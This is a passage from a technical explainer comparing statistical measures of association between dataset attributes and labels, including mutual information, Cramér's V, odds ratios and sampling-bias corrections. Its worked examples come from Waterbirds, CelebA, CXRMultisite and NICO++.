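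In a dataset, the counterpart is an attribute such as a file number. If each of the 4,795 Waterbirds training pictures has its own number, the number determines the label, and Theil's U for the label is 1. Even the arithmetic version of normalised MI is 0.12, higher than for sex and hair colour in CelebA. This objection applies to attributes with many values and few examples of each, such as the patient or the photographer, but it hardly matters for the background in Waterbirds. If all tables with the right number of pictures per background are equally likely, the correction is about 7 nats, compared with a total MI of 1,789 nats for the whole training set.

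*Proof of biased behavior of Normalized Mutual Information* (Mahmoudi and Jemielniak, 2024) also argues mathematically that NMI becomes biased as the number of communities grows, and considers it unsuitable for evaluating community-detection algorithms. Jerdee and colleagues prefer to keep the measure and subtract the information needed to specify the contingency table, which the standard version omits. *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* (Vinh, Epps and Bailey, 2010) instead adjusts for the agreement expected by chance.

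The other objection is that the divisor in all the symmetric versions depends on the algorithm's grouping as well as the correct one, so normalising can change which grouping scores higher. The same problem arises when ranking several attributes against one label. Suppose somebody recorded the Waterbirds backgrounds as two kinds of forest, plus ocean and lake, instead of just land and water, and that land and water were each split evenly in a way unrelated to the birds. The MI with the label would still be 0.373, but the entropy of the attribute would rise by 0.693 nats and the arithmetic score would drop from 0.67 to 0.41. If the detailed version were slightly more informative about the label than the simple one, it would have a higher MI but still a much lower NMI.

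Jerdee and colleagues recommend normalising by the entropy of the correct grouping alone. This gives a measure with the same form as Theil's U for the label. They point out that only this divisor both gives a perfect match a score of 1 and always keeps groupings in the same order as the unnormalised measure.

However, they recommend this together with the correction for too many groups. Without the correction, it did worse than the arithmetic version in their tests on artificial networks, more often favouring an algorithm that found far too many communities. Symmetric divisors partly make up for the missing correction, because a grouping with many groups has a high entropy. For example, the file number has a Theil's U of 1 but an arithmetic score of 0.12. So Theil's U seems good for ranking attributes with few values, but risky if the list includes something like a patient number.

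Jerdee and colleagues assume a single correct grouping when they argue for this divisor, so their argument doesn't settle how to compare datasets with different labels. For example, Theil's U divides by 0.542 nats for Waterbirds and 0.421 nats for CelebA. Jerdee and colleagues also accept that a symmetric measure may be preferable when neither grouping is the correct one. This could apply when checking whether two attributes, such as the hospital and the type of X-ray machine, largely duplicate each other.

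## Cramér's V

Cramér's V is a rescaled version of chi-squared, a statistic for testing whether two categorical variables are related. Harald Cramér introduced it in his 1946 textbook *Mathematical Methods of Statistics*. Like mutual information, it compares the contingency table with the one we would see if attribute and label were unrelated, but it uses squared differences between counts instead of logarithms of ratios.

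### From the counts to V

The first step is to find each group's expected count, the number of examples it would have without an association:

E = row total × column total / n

Here n is the total number of examples. For waterbirds on water, E is 1,113 × 1,241 / 4,795, or 288, while the observed count O is 1,057. Chi-squared adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

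| Waterbirds, training set | O | E | O − E | (O − E)² / E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,729.1 | 768.9 | 216.7 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 952.9 | −768.9 | 620.5 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 824.9 | −768.9 | 716.7 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 288.1 | 768.9 | 2,052.6 |
| **Total** | 4,795 | 4,795 | 0 | **3,606.5** |

The observed and expected counts differ by the same amount in all four cells because they have the same row and column totals. This difference contributes most to chi-squared in the cell with the smallest expected count.

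For CelebA, chi-squared is 15,366, more than four times as high, although the association is much weaker. This is because CelebA has 34 times as many pictures, and chi-squared grows in proportion to n when the proportions stay the same. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also point out that chi-squared has no clear units or intuitive bounds. A high chi-squared is good evidence that an association did not arise by chance, but in a large dataset the association can still be tiny. With as many pictures as CelebA, a V of only 0.01 would give a chi-squared of 16, which chance alone would produce less than once in 10,000 samples.

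Dividing by n removes the effect of the dataset's size and gives *phi squared*:

φ² = χ² / n

φ² is 0.752 for Waterbirds and 0.094 for CelebA. It can't exceed 1 in a two-by-two table, but it can in larger ones. For example, a reader of the website Real Statistics asked about a chi-squared of 2,044 from a sample of 1,945, which gives a φ² of about 1.05.

Rewriting φ² with conditional proportions shows how high it can go:

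φ² = Σ p(a|y) p(y|a) − 1

Since p(a|y) is at most 1, and the values of p(y|a) for any one attribute value add up to 1, the sum can't exceed the number of attribute values. By the same reasoning, it can't exceed the number of labels. In a table with r rows and c columns, the maximum of φ² is therefore the smaller of r − 1 and c − 1. Cramér divided by this maximum and took the square root:

V = √( φ² / min(r − 1, c − 1) )

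The divisor is 1 for both Waterbirds and CelebA, so V is the square root of φ². This gives V = 0.867 for Waterbirds and V = 0.307 for CelebA.

V is 0 only when every observed count equals its expected count. It is 1 when the variable with more values determines the other. If both have the same number of values, each must determine the other for V to be 1.

Karl Pearson had earlier proposed another way to rescale chi-squared, the *contingency coefficient* √( φ² / (1 + φ²) ). It never reaches 1, and its maximum depends on the size of the table (0.71 for two by two). Values from different systems of classification are not comparable, which Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* lists as a disadvantage. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues print the formula with a minus sign instead of a plus, which would give an impossible 1.74 for Waterbirds.

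### V as a correlation

In a two-by-two table, V is the absolute value of the ordinary Pearson correlation. To see this, give waterbirds and water backgrounds the value 1, and landbirds and land backgrounds the value 0. The correlation between the two columns of zeros and ones is

φ = [ p(a,y) − p(a) p(y) ] / √( p(a) (1 − p(a)) p(y) (1 − p(y)) )

which for Waterbirds is (0.2204 − 0.0601) / (0.438 × 0.422), or 0.867. The numerator is the difference in the table above divided by n. Squaring it and dividing by each of the four expected shares in turn gives four terms that add up to the square of this correlation.

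Ben-Shachar, Patil and colleagues (2023) note in *Phi, Fei, Fo, Fum*, a review of measures based on chi-squared, that φ is also the Matthews correlation coefficient, which machine-learning researchers use to score classifiers with two labels. A classifier that labels every bird by its background would therefore have a Matthews coefficient of 0.867 on the training set, the same as V. V has no sign, so it would not change if the two backgrounds were swapped.

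V is also the geometric mean of two differences between conditional proportions. In Waterbirds, 85.2% of the pictures with water show a waterbird, against 1.6% of those with land, a gap of 83.6 percentage points. 95.0% of waterbirds are on water, against 5.0% of landbirds, a gap of 90.0 points. In CelebA, the proportion with blond hair differs by 22.2 points between women and men, and the proportion of women differs by 42.6 points between blond and other people, which gives a V of 0.307. Quoting only one gap could make the association seem stronger or weaker than V suggests.

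V² is the share of the label's *Gini impurity* that the attribute removes, much as Theil's U is the share of its entropy. The Gini impurity of the label is the chance that two randomly drawn examples have different labels. *Factoring a 2 x 2 contingency table* (Luck, 2019) shows that φ² is equivalent to the Gini information gain, which a common decision-tree algorithm uses to choose its splits. Knowing the background removes 75% of the Gini impurity and 69% of the entropy in Waterbirds, while knowing the sex removes 9% and 14% in CelebA. The same 75% and 9% are the reductions in squared error for someone who forecasts the probability of each label, so V corresponds to squared error as mutual information corresponds to log loss.

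### Attributes with more values than the label

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of patients from four hospitals, where the attribute is the hospital and the label is the diagnosis. Two of the hospitals supply only healthy patients and the other two only sick ones. V is 1, because the hospital determines the diagnosis.

A related measure, Tschuprow's T, gives a lower score. It divides φ² by the geometric mean of r − 1 and c − 1 instead of the smaller of the two:

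T = √( φ² / √((r − 1)(c − 1)) )

In this example φ² is 1 and T is √(1/√3), or about 0.76. Ben-Shachar and colleagues explain that T reaches 1 only if each variable determines the other, which requires a square table. They give the example of foods classified by product type (soy, milk or meat) and by whether they are vegan. The product type determines whether a food is vegan, but a non-vegan food could be milk or meat, so V is 1 and T is 0.84.

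The arithmetic version of NMI is lower still in the example with four hospitals, at 0.67. If the concern is that a model will use the hospital to predict the diagnosis, V gives the most useful value of the three, because the hospital predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

V is also less affected than symmetric NMI by irrelevant detail in the attribute, at least when the label has two values. Splitting the Waterbirds backgrounds into the four types described earlier lowers NMI but leaves V at 0.867, because φ² doesn't change and the smaller dimension of the table is still two. The same split lowers T to 0.66. With three or more labels, V can fall too, because extra attribute values can increase min(r − 1, c − 1).

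The drawback of V is that it is also 1 for an attribute such as the file number, for which T is only 0.12. Theil's U for the label has the same problem. The problem is partly due to small samples, and Wicher Bergsma has proposed a correction to V for these.

### The link to mutual information

When the association is weak, mutual information in nats is about half of φ². To derive this, write each group's share of the data as its expected share times 1 + e:

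p(a,y) = p(a) p(y) (1 + e)

Here e is the relative surplus or shortfall, so a group with 10% more examples than expected has e = 0.1. Putting this into the two formulas gives

φ² = Σ p(a) p(y) e²

I(A;Y) = Σ p(a) p(y) (1 + e) ln(1 + e)

For small e, (1 + e) ln(1 + e) is approximately e + e²/2. The terms in e add up to zero, because the surpluses and shortfalls cancel out over the whole table. What remains is

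I(A;Y) ≈ ½ Σ p(a) p(y) e² = φ² / 2

In a larger table, φ² equals V² times min(r − 1, c − 1), so the same V corresponds to more mutual information. Multiplying φ² by 0.72 instead of 0.5 gives the mutual information in bits.

In a dataset with two equally common labels and two equally common backgrounds, where the background matches the label in 80% of the pictures, V is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The approximation gives a mutual information of 0.18 nats, fairly close to the exact value of 0.193 even though the association is not very weak. The NMI is 0.28, less than half of V.

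As an association weakens, NMI shrinks faster than V, because mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of V. If the backgrounds matched in 55% of the pictures, V would be 0.1 and NMI 0.007. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found the same pattern in 20 datasets of facial expressions, where NMI and Theil's U were much lower than V and T. Most of this difference probably comes from the squared relationship, though they describe it as "low sensitivity". All the measures ranked the datasets in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.91 between every pair. The researchers recommend V, partly because its values are more spread out between 0 and 1.

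The approximation is reliable only when every group is close to its expected size, and a low V does not guarantee this. In CelebA, blond men are so scarce that their e is −0.86, and the approximation gives a mutual information of 0.047 nats when the exact value is 0.058. For Waterbirds, the approximation gives 0.376 nats and the exact value is 0.373, but the close match is a coincidence, because the derivation assumes that e is small and e is 2.67 for waterbirds on water.

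### The ceiling set by the margins

In a two-by-two table, V can reach 1 only if the label and the attribute have the same marginal proportions. *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables* (Olivier and Bell, 2013) gives the example of a medical study with two equal-sized groups and death as the outcome. V could reach 1 only if exactly half the patients died. If 10% of all patients died, all in the same group, V would be only 0.33.

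The same limit affects CelebA. In the version with no blond men and the same margins, V would be

√( (24,267 / 138,503) / (94,509 / 68,261) ) = 0.356

The formula divides the odds of being blond by the odds of being a woman and takes the square root. With the margins fixed, V would therefore rise only from 0.307 to 0.356 if there were no blond men. The highest V possible with these margins is 0.49, which would require every blond person to be male. For Waterbirds, the maximum V in the actual direction of the association is 0.93.

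One possible correction is to divide φ by its ceiling, which gives 0.86 for CelebA and 0.93 for Waterbirds. Olivier and Bell mention this proposal, along with a warning about using it when the margins are very different. The corrected score is the relative shortfall in the group that would empty first if the association got stronger. Compared with what they would have without an association, CelebA has 86% fewer blond men and Waterbirds has 93% fewer waterbirds on land. A score of 1 therefore means that this group is empty, which doesn't imply that the attribute determines the label.

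Dominguez-Catena and colleagues recommend a measure of this form, called Ducher's Z, for judging single groups. They prefer it to normalised pointwise mutual information, which can give very different values for an empty group and a nearly empty one. In one facial-expression dataset, people aged over 70 are missing from the "disgust" faces and very rare among the "fear" faces. Normalised pointwise mutual information is −1 for disgust but only −0.22 for fear, while Ducher's Z is −1 for disgust and −0.9 for fear.

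### CXRMultisite and the odds ratio

The CXRMultisite collection of chest X-rays shows how much the margins can hide. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. They mixed two existing collections, MIMIC from a hospital in Boston and CheXpert from Stanford, so that 90% of the training images with pneumonia came from MIMIC and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert. In the test data they reversed the proportions. A model with ordinary training classified only 37% of the test images correctly, which Puli and colleagues take as evidence that it was using differences between the hospitals' images instead of signs of pneumonia.

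Yang and colleagues followed the same 90% rule but kept far more healthy X-rays than X-rays with pneumonia. They give the total and the sizes of the largest and smallest groups, and the rule implies roughly these counts for the other two:

| CXRMultisite, training set | Boston | Stanford | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | about 33,305 | 299,089 | about 332,394 |
| Pneumonia | about 5,166 | 574 | about 5,740 |
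| Total | about 38,471 | about 299,663 | 338,134 |

Despite the 90% rule, Yang and colleagues report a V of only 0.32, almost the same as for CelebA. V is low because one of the two gaps between conditional proportions is small. Boston supplies 90% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of the healthy ones, a gap of 80 points. But only 13.4% of the Boston X-rays show pneumonia, against 0.2% of those from Stanford, a gap of 13 points. If half of all the X-rays showed pneumonia and the 90% rule still held, both gaps would be 80 points and V would be 0.8.

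The *odds ratio* doesn't depend on how common pneumonia is. The odds of a label are the number of examples with it divided by the number without it, and the odds ratio divides the odds at one attribute value by the odds at another. In CXRMultisite the odds of pneumonia are 5,166 to 33,305 in Boston and 574 to 299,089 at Stanford, so the odds ratio is about 81. This follows from the 90% rule, which makes the odds that an X-ray comes from Boston nine to one if it shows pneumonia and one to nine if it is healthy. Doubling the X-rays with pneumonia, or those from one hospital, would not change the odds ratio if the proportions within that group stayed the same.

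| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CXRMultisite |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, from the counts | 0.867 | 0.307 | 0.325 |
| Ceiling in the same direction | 0.930 | 0.356 | 0.367 |
| V divided by its ceiling | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Odds ratio | 359 | 15 | 81 |
| Mutual information, in nats | 0.373 | 0.058 | 0.029 |

CelebA and CXRMultisite have nearly the same V, but CXRMultisite has more than five times the odds ratio and only half the mutual information. For CXRMultisite, the approximation φ²/2 is 0.053, almost twice the true mutual information, because the dataset has nearly eight times as many pneumonia X-rays from Boston as it would without an association.

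Whether V or the odds ratio matters more depends on how a researcher will use the data. Researchers often show a model more examples of a rare label during training. If they did this with CXRMultisite until half of the X-rays showed pneumonia, V would rise from 0.32 to 0.8, while the odds ratio would stay at 81. So the odds ratio is probably the better warning here.

Olivier and Bell prefer the odds ratio for two-by-two tables because it has no upper limit. The odds ratio increases without bound as V approaches its limit, and it is infinite for the version of CelebA with no blond men. This makes an empty group easy to notice, although a small dataset can have an empty group by chance.

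Luck argues against using the odds ratio alone, because very different proportions can give the same value. An odds ratio of 81 could mean that a label's frequency is 90% at one hospital and 10% at another, or 50% and 1.2%, or 7.5% and 0.1%. The gap is 80 percentage points in the first case and about 7 in the last. A table with more than two rows or columns has no single odds ratio, so one would have to choose which values to compare.

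### Cohen's conventions

Researchers often describe values of V using conventions from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who called a φ of 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. To apply these thresholds to V, one divides each by the square root of min(r − 1, c − 1). With six attribute values and at least six labels, the thresholds become 0.04, 0.13 and 0.22. Because V is φ divided by the same square root, "small", "medium" and "large" still describe φ, whose maximum is higher in larger tables.

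By these conventions, Waterbirds has a large association, and CelebA and CXRMultisite have medium ones. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues use the same numbers as upper limits, so values below 0.1 are small, below 0.3 medium and below 0.5 large. CelebA would then move up to large, and Waterbirds would be above the highest limit.

Cohen meant the conventions for planning studies in the behavioural sciences, and they don't indicate how a classifier will behave. His *A power primer* (1992) uses them to work out how many participants a study needs to detect an effect. Olivier and Bell say that the conventions help when nobody knows how large an effect must be to matter in practice, but should not replace that knowledge. MRC CBU's *Rules of thumb on magnitudes of effect sizes*, a page on a research unit's statistics wiki, cites advice to take effect sizes from the context where possible instead of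 using "canned" ones like Cohen's.

The margins also limit how high V can be. With CelebA's margins, the maximum is 0.49, so even the strongest possible association would not count as large. The same size category can also cover very different odds ratios. When both variables are evenly split, a V of 0.3 corresponds to an odds ratio of 3.4. CelebA and CXRMultisite have a similar V, but their odds ratios are 15 and 81.

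Olivier and Bell suggest odds ratios of 1.22, 1.86 and 3 as small, medium and large for studies with two groups of equal size. The odds ratios for Waterbirds, CelebA and CXRMultisite are all far above 3, so these thresholds wouldn't tell them apart.

Associations that most people would consider strong can also fall short of Cohen's threshold for a "large" effect. Ben-Shachar and colleagues calculate a V of 0.46 between sex and survival on the Titanic, where 73% of the women and 21% of the men survived.

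Yao and colleagues compared V across their own datasets instead of using fixed thresholds such as Cohen's. They described the spurious correlations as relatively weak in three datasets, where V was much lower than in the others. However, a difference in V between two datasets may still come from their marginal distributions.

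## Estimating the measures from a finite sample

Differences in V between datasets can also come from their sizes. Even if the attribute and label are unrelated in the population, their V in a sample is almost never exactly zero. With few examples or many categories, chance alone can produce a V that looks like a real association.

Suppose a sample of 100 pictures has 50 waterbirds and 50 water backgrounds, and the background has nothing to do with the type of bird. All three measures are zero only if exactly 25 of the waterbirds are on water, which has a probability of 16%. V is 0.12 whether 28 or 22 of them are on water, because it has no sign. Deviations in opposite directions therefore can't cancel out, and the average V over many samples is above zero. A typical V here (the root mean square) is 0.10, which is a small effect by Cohen's conventions.

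### The size of the bias

All the values so far are *plug-in estimates*, which use observed proportions in place of true probabilities. A plug-in entropy is too low on average. If p̂ is an observed proportion and p the true one, then

−Σ p̂ log p̂ ≤ −Σ p̂ log p

because the observed proportions always fit the sample at least as well as the true ones do. Over many samples, the right-hand side averages out to the true entropy. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, shows that the average shortfall is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and true distributions. For a variable with m categories and a large sample of n examples, this is about (m − 1)/(2n) nats.

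MI is H(A) + H(Y) − H(A,Y). In a table with r rows and c columns, the joint entropy has rc categories, far more than either of the others, so it has the largest shortfall. Subtracting it makes MI too high:

bias of MI ≈ (rc − 1)/(2n) − (r − 1)/(2n) − (c − 1)/(2n) = (r − 1)(c − 1)/(2n)

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) derives this formula in the same way, leaving out terms that shrink faster than 1/n.

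For V, the starting point is that φ² averages (r − 1)(c − 1)/(n − 1) when the variables are independent. Dividing by the smaller of r − 1 and c − 1 and taking the square root gives the noise level:

V from chance ≈ √( (max(r, c) − 1) / (n − 1) )

Only the larger dimension of the table matters here. NICO++, the photograph collection with 60 classes, also records six contexts, such as grass and water, so its table has 360 cells:

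| | Rows × columns | n | MI from chance | V from chance | Actual MI | Actual V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 × 2 | 4,795 | 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.373 | 0.867 |
| NICO++ | 60 × 6 | 62,657 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| NICO++, if it had 1,000 images | 60 × 6 | 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.24 | | |

Yang and colleagues report a V of 0.20 for the full NICO++ training set, and chance accounts for very little of it. In a sample of 1,000 images, unrelated classes and contexts would typically give a higher V than that. A random sample of 1,000 of the real images would give a V of about 0.31, because the square of the V due to chance adds to the square of the true V. In Waterbirds the bias is negligible because the table is small and the association is strong.

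Even in a modest table, the bias can be larger than a weak association. Bâ simulated a motor-insurance portfolio with three age classes of driver and four levels of claim severity, whose true MI is 0.0097 nats. With 100 drivers, the bias is 0.03 nats, about three times the true MI. Bâ recommends a correction for samples of up to 200 and considers it unimportant from 500 onwards. These thresholds can't be a general rule, because the size of the bias depends on how n compares with (r − 1)(c − 1). At n = 500, the bias in the insurance example is still 0.006 nats, more than half the true MI, and for a table the size of NICO++'s it would be about 0.3 nats.

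The plug-in estimate of MI can also be biased downward, as Paninski points out. If every bird in Waterbirds were on its matching background, two of the four cells would be empty in the population, and MI would equal the entropy of the label. The plug-in estimate would then be too low on average, because plug-in estimates of entropy are biased downward. Subtracting (r − 1)(c − 1)/(2n) would lower it further.

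### Correcting entropy and mutual information

Neuroscientists often have to estimate information from short recordings of nerve cells. Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, proposed calculating the average error directly, where earlier researchers had used ad hoc corrections. The simplest correction of this kind is the *Miller–Madow* estimate, which adds the expected shortfall back to the plug-in entropy:

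H_MM = H_plug-in + (m̂ − 1)/(2n)

Here m̂ is the number of categories that occur in the sample. Applying the correction to all three entropies in MI subtracts (K − r − c + 1)/(2n), where K is the number of non-empty cells. If no cell is empty, this is the formula above. In the version of Waterbirds with only matching backgrounds, K is 2, and the correction raises MI by 1/(2n), as it should.

The *jackknife* estimates the bias from the sample itself. It leaves out one example at a time, averages the resulting entropies, and uses the drop to extrapolate to a larger sample:

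H_JK = n H_plug-in − (n − 1) × (average entropy with one example left out)

Both corrections fail when n is not much larger than the number of categories. Suppose a variable has 500 equally common values, so its entropy is 6.2 nats. A sample of ten can contain at most ten of those values, which limits the plug-in entropy to 2.3 nats. Miller–Madow can add at most half a nat, because m̂ can't exceed n. Paninski shows that the jackknife adds about one nat in such extreme cases. He also proves that no estimator is guaranteed to converge to the true entropy if the number of examples grows more slowly than the number of categories raised to some fixed power below one.

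Paninski's rule of thumb for the worst case is that bias matters more than random scatter when n (ln m)² / m² is below 1. For the 360 cells of NICO++, that means below about 3,700 images. The real dataset is well above this size, while a subset of 1,000 images is well below it.

*Adjusted mutual information* (AMI) takes a different approach. Vinh and colleagues subtract the MI expected by chance from both the observed MI and its upper limit:

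AMI = (I − E[I]) / (½(H(A) + H(Y)) − E[I])

E[I] is the average MI over all ways of shuffling the attribute values among the examples, which leaves the margins unchanged. An exact formula gives this average without any shuffling. The version of AMI above uses the arithmetic mean of the entropies, and the other NMI divisors give other versions. AMI is 0 on average for unrelated variables and 1 for a perfect match, and it can be slightly negative.

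For NICO++ with 1,000 images, chance alone would produce an NMI of about 0.05, more than the 0.04 of the real dataset, while AMI would be close to zero. AMI also handles the file number, which determines the label only because each picture has a different one. The file numbers still determine the label after any shuffle, so I and E[I] are equal and AMI is exactly 0. Miller–Madow does not correct this case, because the attribute has as many categories as there are non-empty cells and the two corrections cancel.

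### Correcting V

V and Tschuprow's T can be far too high in small samples, according to Bergsma (2013), in *A bias-correction for Cramér's and Tschuprow's*, which proposes a correction for both. The first step is to subtract the average φ² of independent variables, stopping at zero:

φ̃² = max( 0, φ² − (r − 1)(c − 1)/(n − 1) )

The second step reduces the numbers of rows and columns:

r̃ = r − (r − 1)²/(n − 1) and c̃ = c − (c − 1)²/(n − 1)

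The corrected measures have the usual form:

Ṽ = √( φ̃² / min(r̃ − 1, c̃ − 1) ) and T̃ = √( φ̃² / √((r̃ − 1)(c̃ − 1)) )

Without the second step, a perfect association would score less than 1. In a square table, this step exactly offsets the subtraction, so a perfect association scores exactly 1. *Cramer's V*, Yanagida's function for the statistical language R, applies this correction by default.

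For the full NICO++ dataset, the correction lowers V only from 0.20 to 0.198. For a random sample of 1,000 of its images, it would bring the typical value from about 0.31 back to 0.20. In Bergsma's simulations, the corrected estimates did about as well as the plug-in ones for two-by-two tables and better for larger tables. The advantage was greatest for large tables and small samples.

The correction can make V too low when the table isn't square. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 X-rays, two from each of 500 patients, and both X-rays of a patient always have the same diagnosis. The patient determines the diagnosis, so V is 1, but the corrected V is only 0.71. If the diagnoses were unrelated to the patients, the uncorrected V would be about 0.71 and the corrected one close to zero. With one X-ray per patient, φ̃² would be exactly zero, because such a table provides no evidence about whether the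 diagnosis depends on the patient.

### Testing for an association

A significance test asks how often unrelated variables would produce a table at least as uneven as the observed one. The chi-squared test compares χ² with the chi-squared distribution with (r − 1)(c − 1) degrees of freedom. The *G test* does the same with mutual information:

G = 2n × MI (in nats)

G is 3,578 for Waterbirds, close to its χ² of 3,607. For CelebA, G is about 18,900 and χ² is 15,366. In a two-by-two table, each statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time when the variables are unrelated, so chance can't plausibly explain the correlation in either dataset. Computing G from MI in bits instead of nats makes it 44% too high.

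The mean of a chi-squared distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so G has a mean of (r − 1)(c − 1), which is equivalent to the bias formula for MI. Bâ checked this on 2,000 simulated two-by-two tables at each of several sample sizes. The mean G was 1.05 with 50 examples and 1.00 with 500, against a theoretical value of 1. Bâ also shows that correcting MI for this bias doesn't change the test, despite warning earlier that uncorrected MI leads to too many false positives. The threshold already allows for the bias, so a correction subtracts the same amount from both G and the threshold.

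In a dataset as large as CelebA, any V above 0.005 is significant at the 5% level. Given CelebA's margins, a V of 0.005 corresponds to a difference of about a third of a percentage point in how often women and men are blond. With 20 pictures, a V of 0.4 would not be significant. P-values therefore can't be used to rank datasets or attributes by strength of association, and they are hardly worth reporting for a large dataset. They are more useful for a table like the one for NICO++ with 1,000 images, where V would have to exceed about 0.26 to be significant.

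Both tests rely on an approximation that gets worse when many cells have small expected counts. A *permutation test* avoids it:

1. Calculate V or MI for the real data.
2. Shuffle the attribute values among the examples, leaving the labels where they are, and calculate it again.
3. Repeat the shuffling, say, 9,999 times.
4. Count how many shuffled values are at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by 10,000. The result is the p-value.

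The average of the shuffled values also estimates the chance level, so a researcher can subtract it from the real value. Shuffling works for more complicated statistics too, including tests of whether a model can detect the attribute in its input.

### Bootstrap intervals

Researchers often use the *bootstrap* to estimate how precise an estimate is, which a permutation test doesn't show. The bootstrap draws n examples from the dataset at random, with replacement, and recalculates the measure. The middle 95% of the values from several thousand draws is a rough confidence interval.

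When the table is small and there are many examples, a formula gives nearly the same interval for MI. The standard error is the standard deviation of the pointwise mutual information over all examples, divided by √n. In Waterbirds this is 0.683 / √4,795, or 0.0099 nats, so the 95% interval runs from 0.354 to 0.392. The bias of 0.0001 is about a hundredth of the standard error.

Intervals also work well for somewhat larger tables if there are enough data. *Generalized Cramér's coefficient via f-divergence for contingency tables* (2022) simulated 100,000 samples from four-by-four tables, each with 5,000 examples, or more than 300 per cell on average. The intervals for a family of V-like measures performed well whether the association was weak or strong.

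With few examples per cell, the bootstrap can mislead badly because it repeats the bias. It treats the sample as the population, and resampling adds more noise. If NICO++ had 1,000 images and no real association, the estimated V would be about 0.24, and the bootstrap values would centre on roughly 0.34. The whole bootstrap interval could lie above an estimate that is already too high. Paninski warns that standard confidence intervals "drastically underestimate the error" in this situation, where estimates cluster tightly around a wrong value.

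### Whether to correct at all

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues choose not to apply sampling corrections. They argue that a dataset can be seen as either a sample from a wider population or a complete population, and that the second view is usually more useful for machine learning because a model trains on one particular dataset. They also object that corrections can "hide and lower the bias of the smaller datasets". They make an exception for datasets without a fixed size, such as images that a generative model produces on demand.

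This argument is correct for training. The model is trained on the same 56 waterbirds on land whether or not that number arose by chance, and ordinary training can't distinguish an accidental association from one that would recur. An accidental association may even be more harmful, because it will be missing from new data, yet the corrected V would be close to zero.

The argument fails when a claim goes beyond those examples. Someone who says that an association holds for a hospital's patients or for photographs on the internet, or who expects to find it in the next batch of data, is treating the dataset as a sample. Comparing datasets of different sizes is also risky. With seven facial expressions and nine age groups, chance alone gives a V of about 0.20 for 200 images and 0.02 for 20,000. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues compare datasets collected in laboratories, from internet searches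 and from films, and draw conclusions about the kinds of bias that each source tends to produce. A correction would make these conclusions safer, because they extend beyond the datasets themselves.

The uncorrected value seems right for describing the data a model trains on, and the corrected value for saying where the association came from or whether it will last. Reporting the chance level next to the uncorrected value would serve both purposes. For large datasets with small tables, such as Waterbirds and CelebA, the choice makes no practical difference.

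### Empty cells

At least one of the 360 combinations of class and context in NICO++ has no training images. An empty cell can mean that the combination is impossible, that whoever collected the data left it out, or that it is rare and the sample missed it by chance. The expected count helps to rule out the last explanation. If attribute and label were unrelated, a cell with an expected count of E would be empty with probability about e^(−E), which is 5% for E = 3.

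NICO++ has 174 images per cell on average, so a cell of typical size would hardly ever be empty by chance. With 1,000 images the average would be 2.8, and about 22 of the 360 cells would be empty by chance if each image were equally likely to fall in any cell. A bootstrap can't reveal this uncertainty, because a cell that is empty in the dataset is empty in every resample.

A common way to get a finite odds ratio from a table with an empty cell is to add 0.5 to every count. In the invented version of CelebA with no blond men, this gives an odds ratio of about 47,000. Adding 0.1 instead would give about 236,000, so the result mostly reflects the number added. Reporting that the cell is empty, along with the number of examples expected in it, is more informative.

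### Several examples from one subject

The formulas for bias and significance assume that the examples are independent, but in many datasets they aren't. Several of the facial-expression datasets that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues studied consist of video frames, and laboratory datasets tend to have few subjects.

Suppose a dataset has 40 video clips, each showing a different person with one expression, and somebody extracts 100 nearly identical frames from each clip. The proportions stay the same, so V and MI don't change, but n rises from 40 to 4,000, and χ² and G increase by a factor of 100. If sex and expression are unrelated and each has two values, the noise level of V is √(1/39), or 0.16. Using the number of frames as n would give 0.016 instead, and a V of 0.16 would look like overwhelming evidence of a correlation, with a χ² of 102 rather than 1.

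The remedy is to count subjects instead of images. In a permutation test, one shuffles the attribute values between people and keeps each person's frames together, and in a bootstrap, one resamples people with all their frames. The same applies to chest X-rays if some patients have several images. This correction is unnecessary if one only wants to describe the training set, where each frame counts separately in the average error.

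### Continuous attributes

Attributes such as age or the brightness of a photograph are continuous. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues sort ages into groups and accept that this loses some information. The choice of groups, or *bins*, can change the result considerably.

Chen, Fushing and Chou (2022), in *Learned practical guidelines for evaluating Conditional Entropy and Mutual Information*, simulated two equally large populations whose measurements follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The true MI between measurement and population is 0.113 nats. They estimated it with different numbers of bins:

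| Bins | MI, 2,000 examples | MI, 20,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.117 | 0.112 |
| 22 | 0.120 | 0.114 |
| 32 | 0.121 | 0.114 |
| 102 | 0.138 | 0.116 |
| 1,002 | 0.346 | 0.138 |

The bias formula explains most of the excess. For 102 bins and 2,000 examples it predicts 101/4,000, or 0.025 nats, which is what Chen and colleagues found. They conclude that the estimates are fairly robust when cells average more than about 30 examples.

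Using too few bins causes the opposite error. Merging values never increases the true MI and usually lowers it. With only two bins, divided at 0.5, the MI would have been 0.075 nats even with unlimited data, a third less than the true value.

Chen and colleagues also compared each estimate with values from simulated tables in which measurement and population were unrelated. Even the poor estimate of 0.346 was above the simulated range of 0.264 to 0.268. They describe these ranges as the middle 95% of the simulated values, but the ranges are far narrower than the chi-squared distribution implies and look more like margins of error for the average. A realistic range would reach about 0.29, which is still below 0.346, so their conclusion holds. An estimate can therefore be three times too high and still be good evidence that some association exists.

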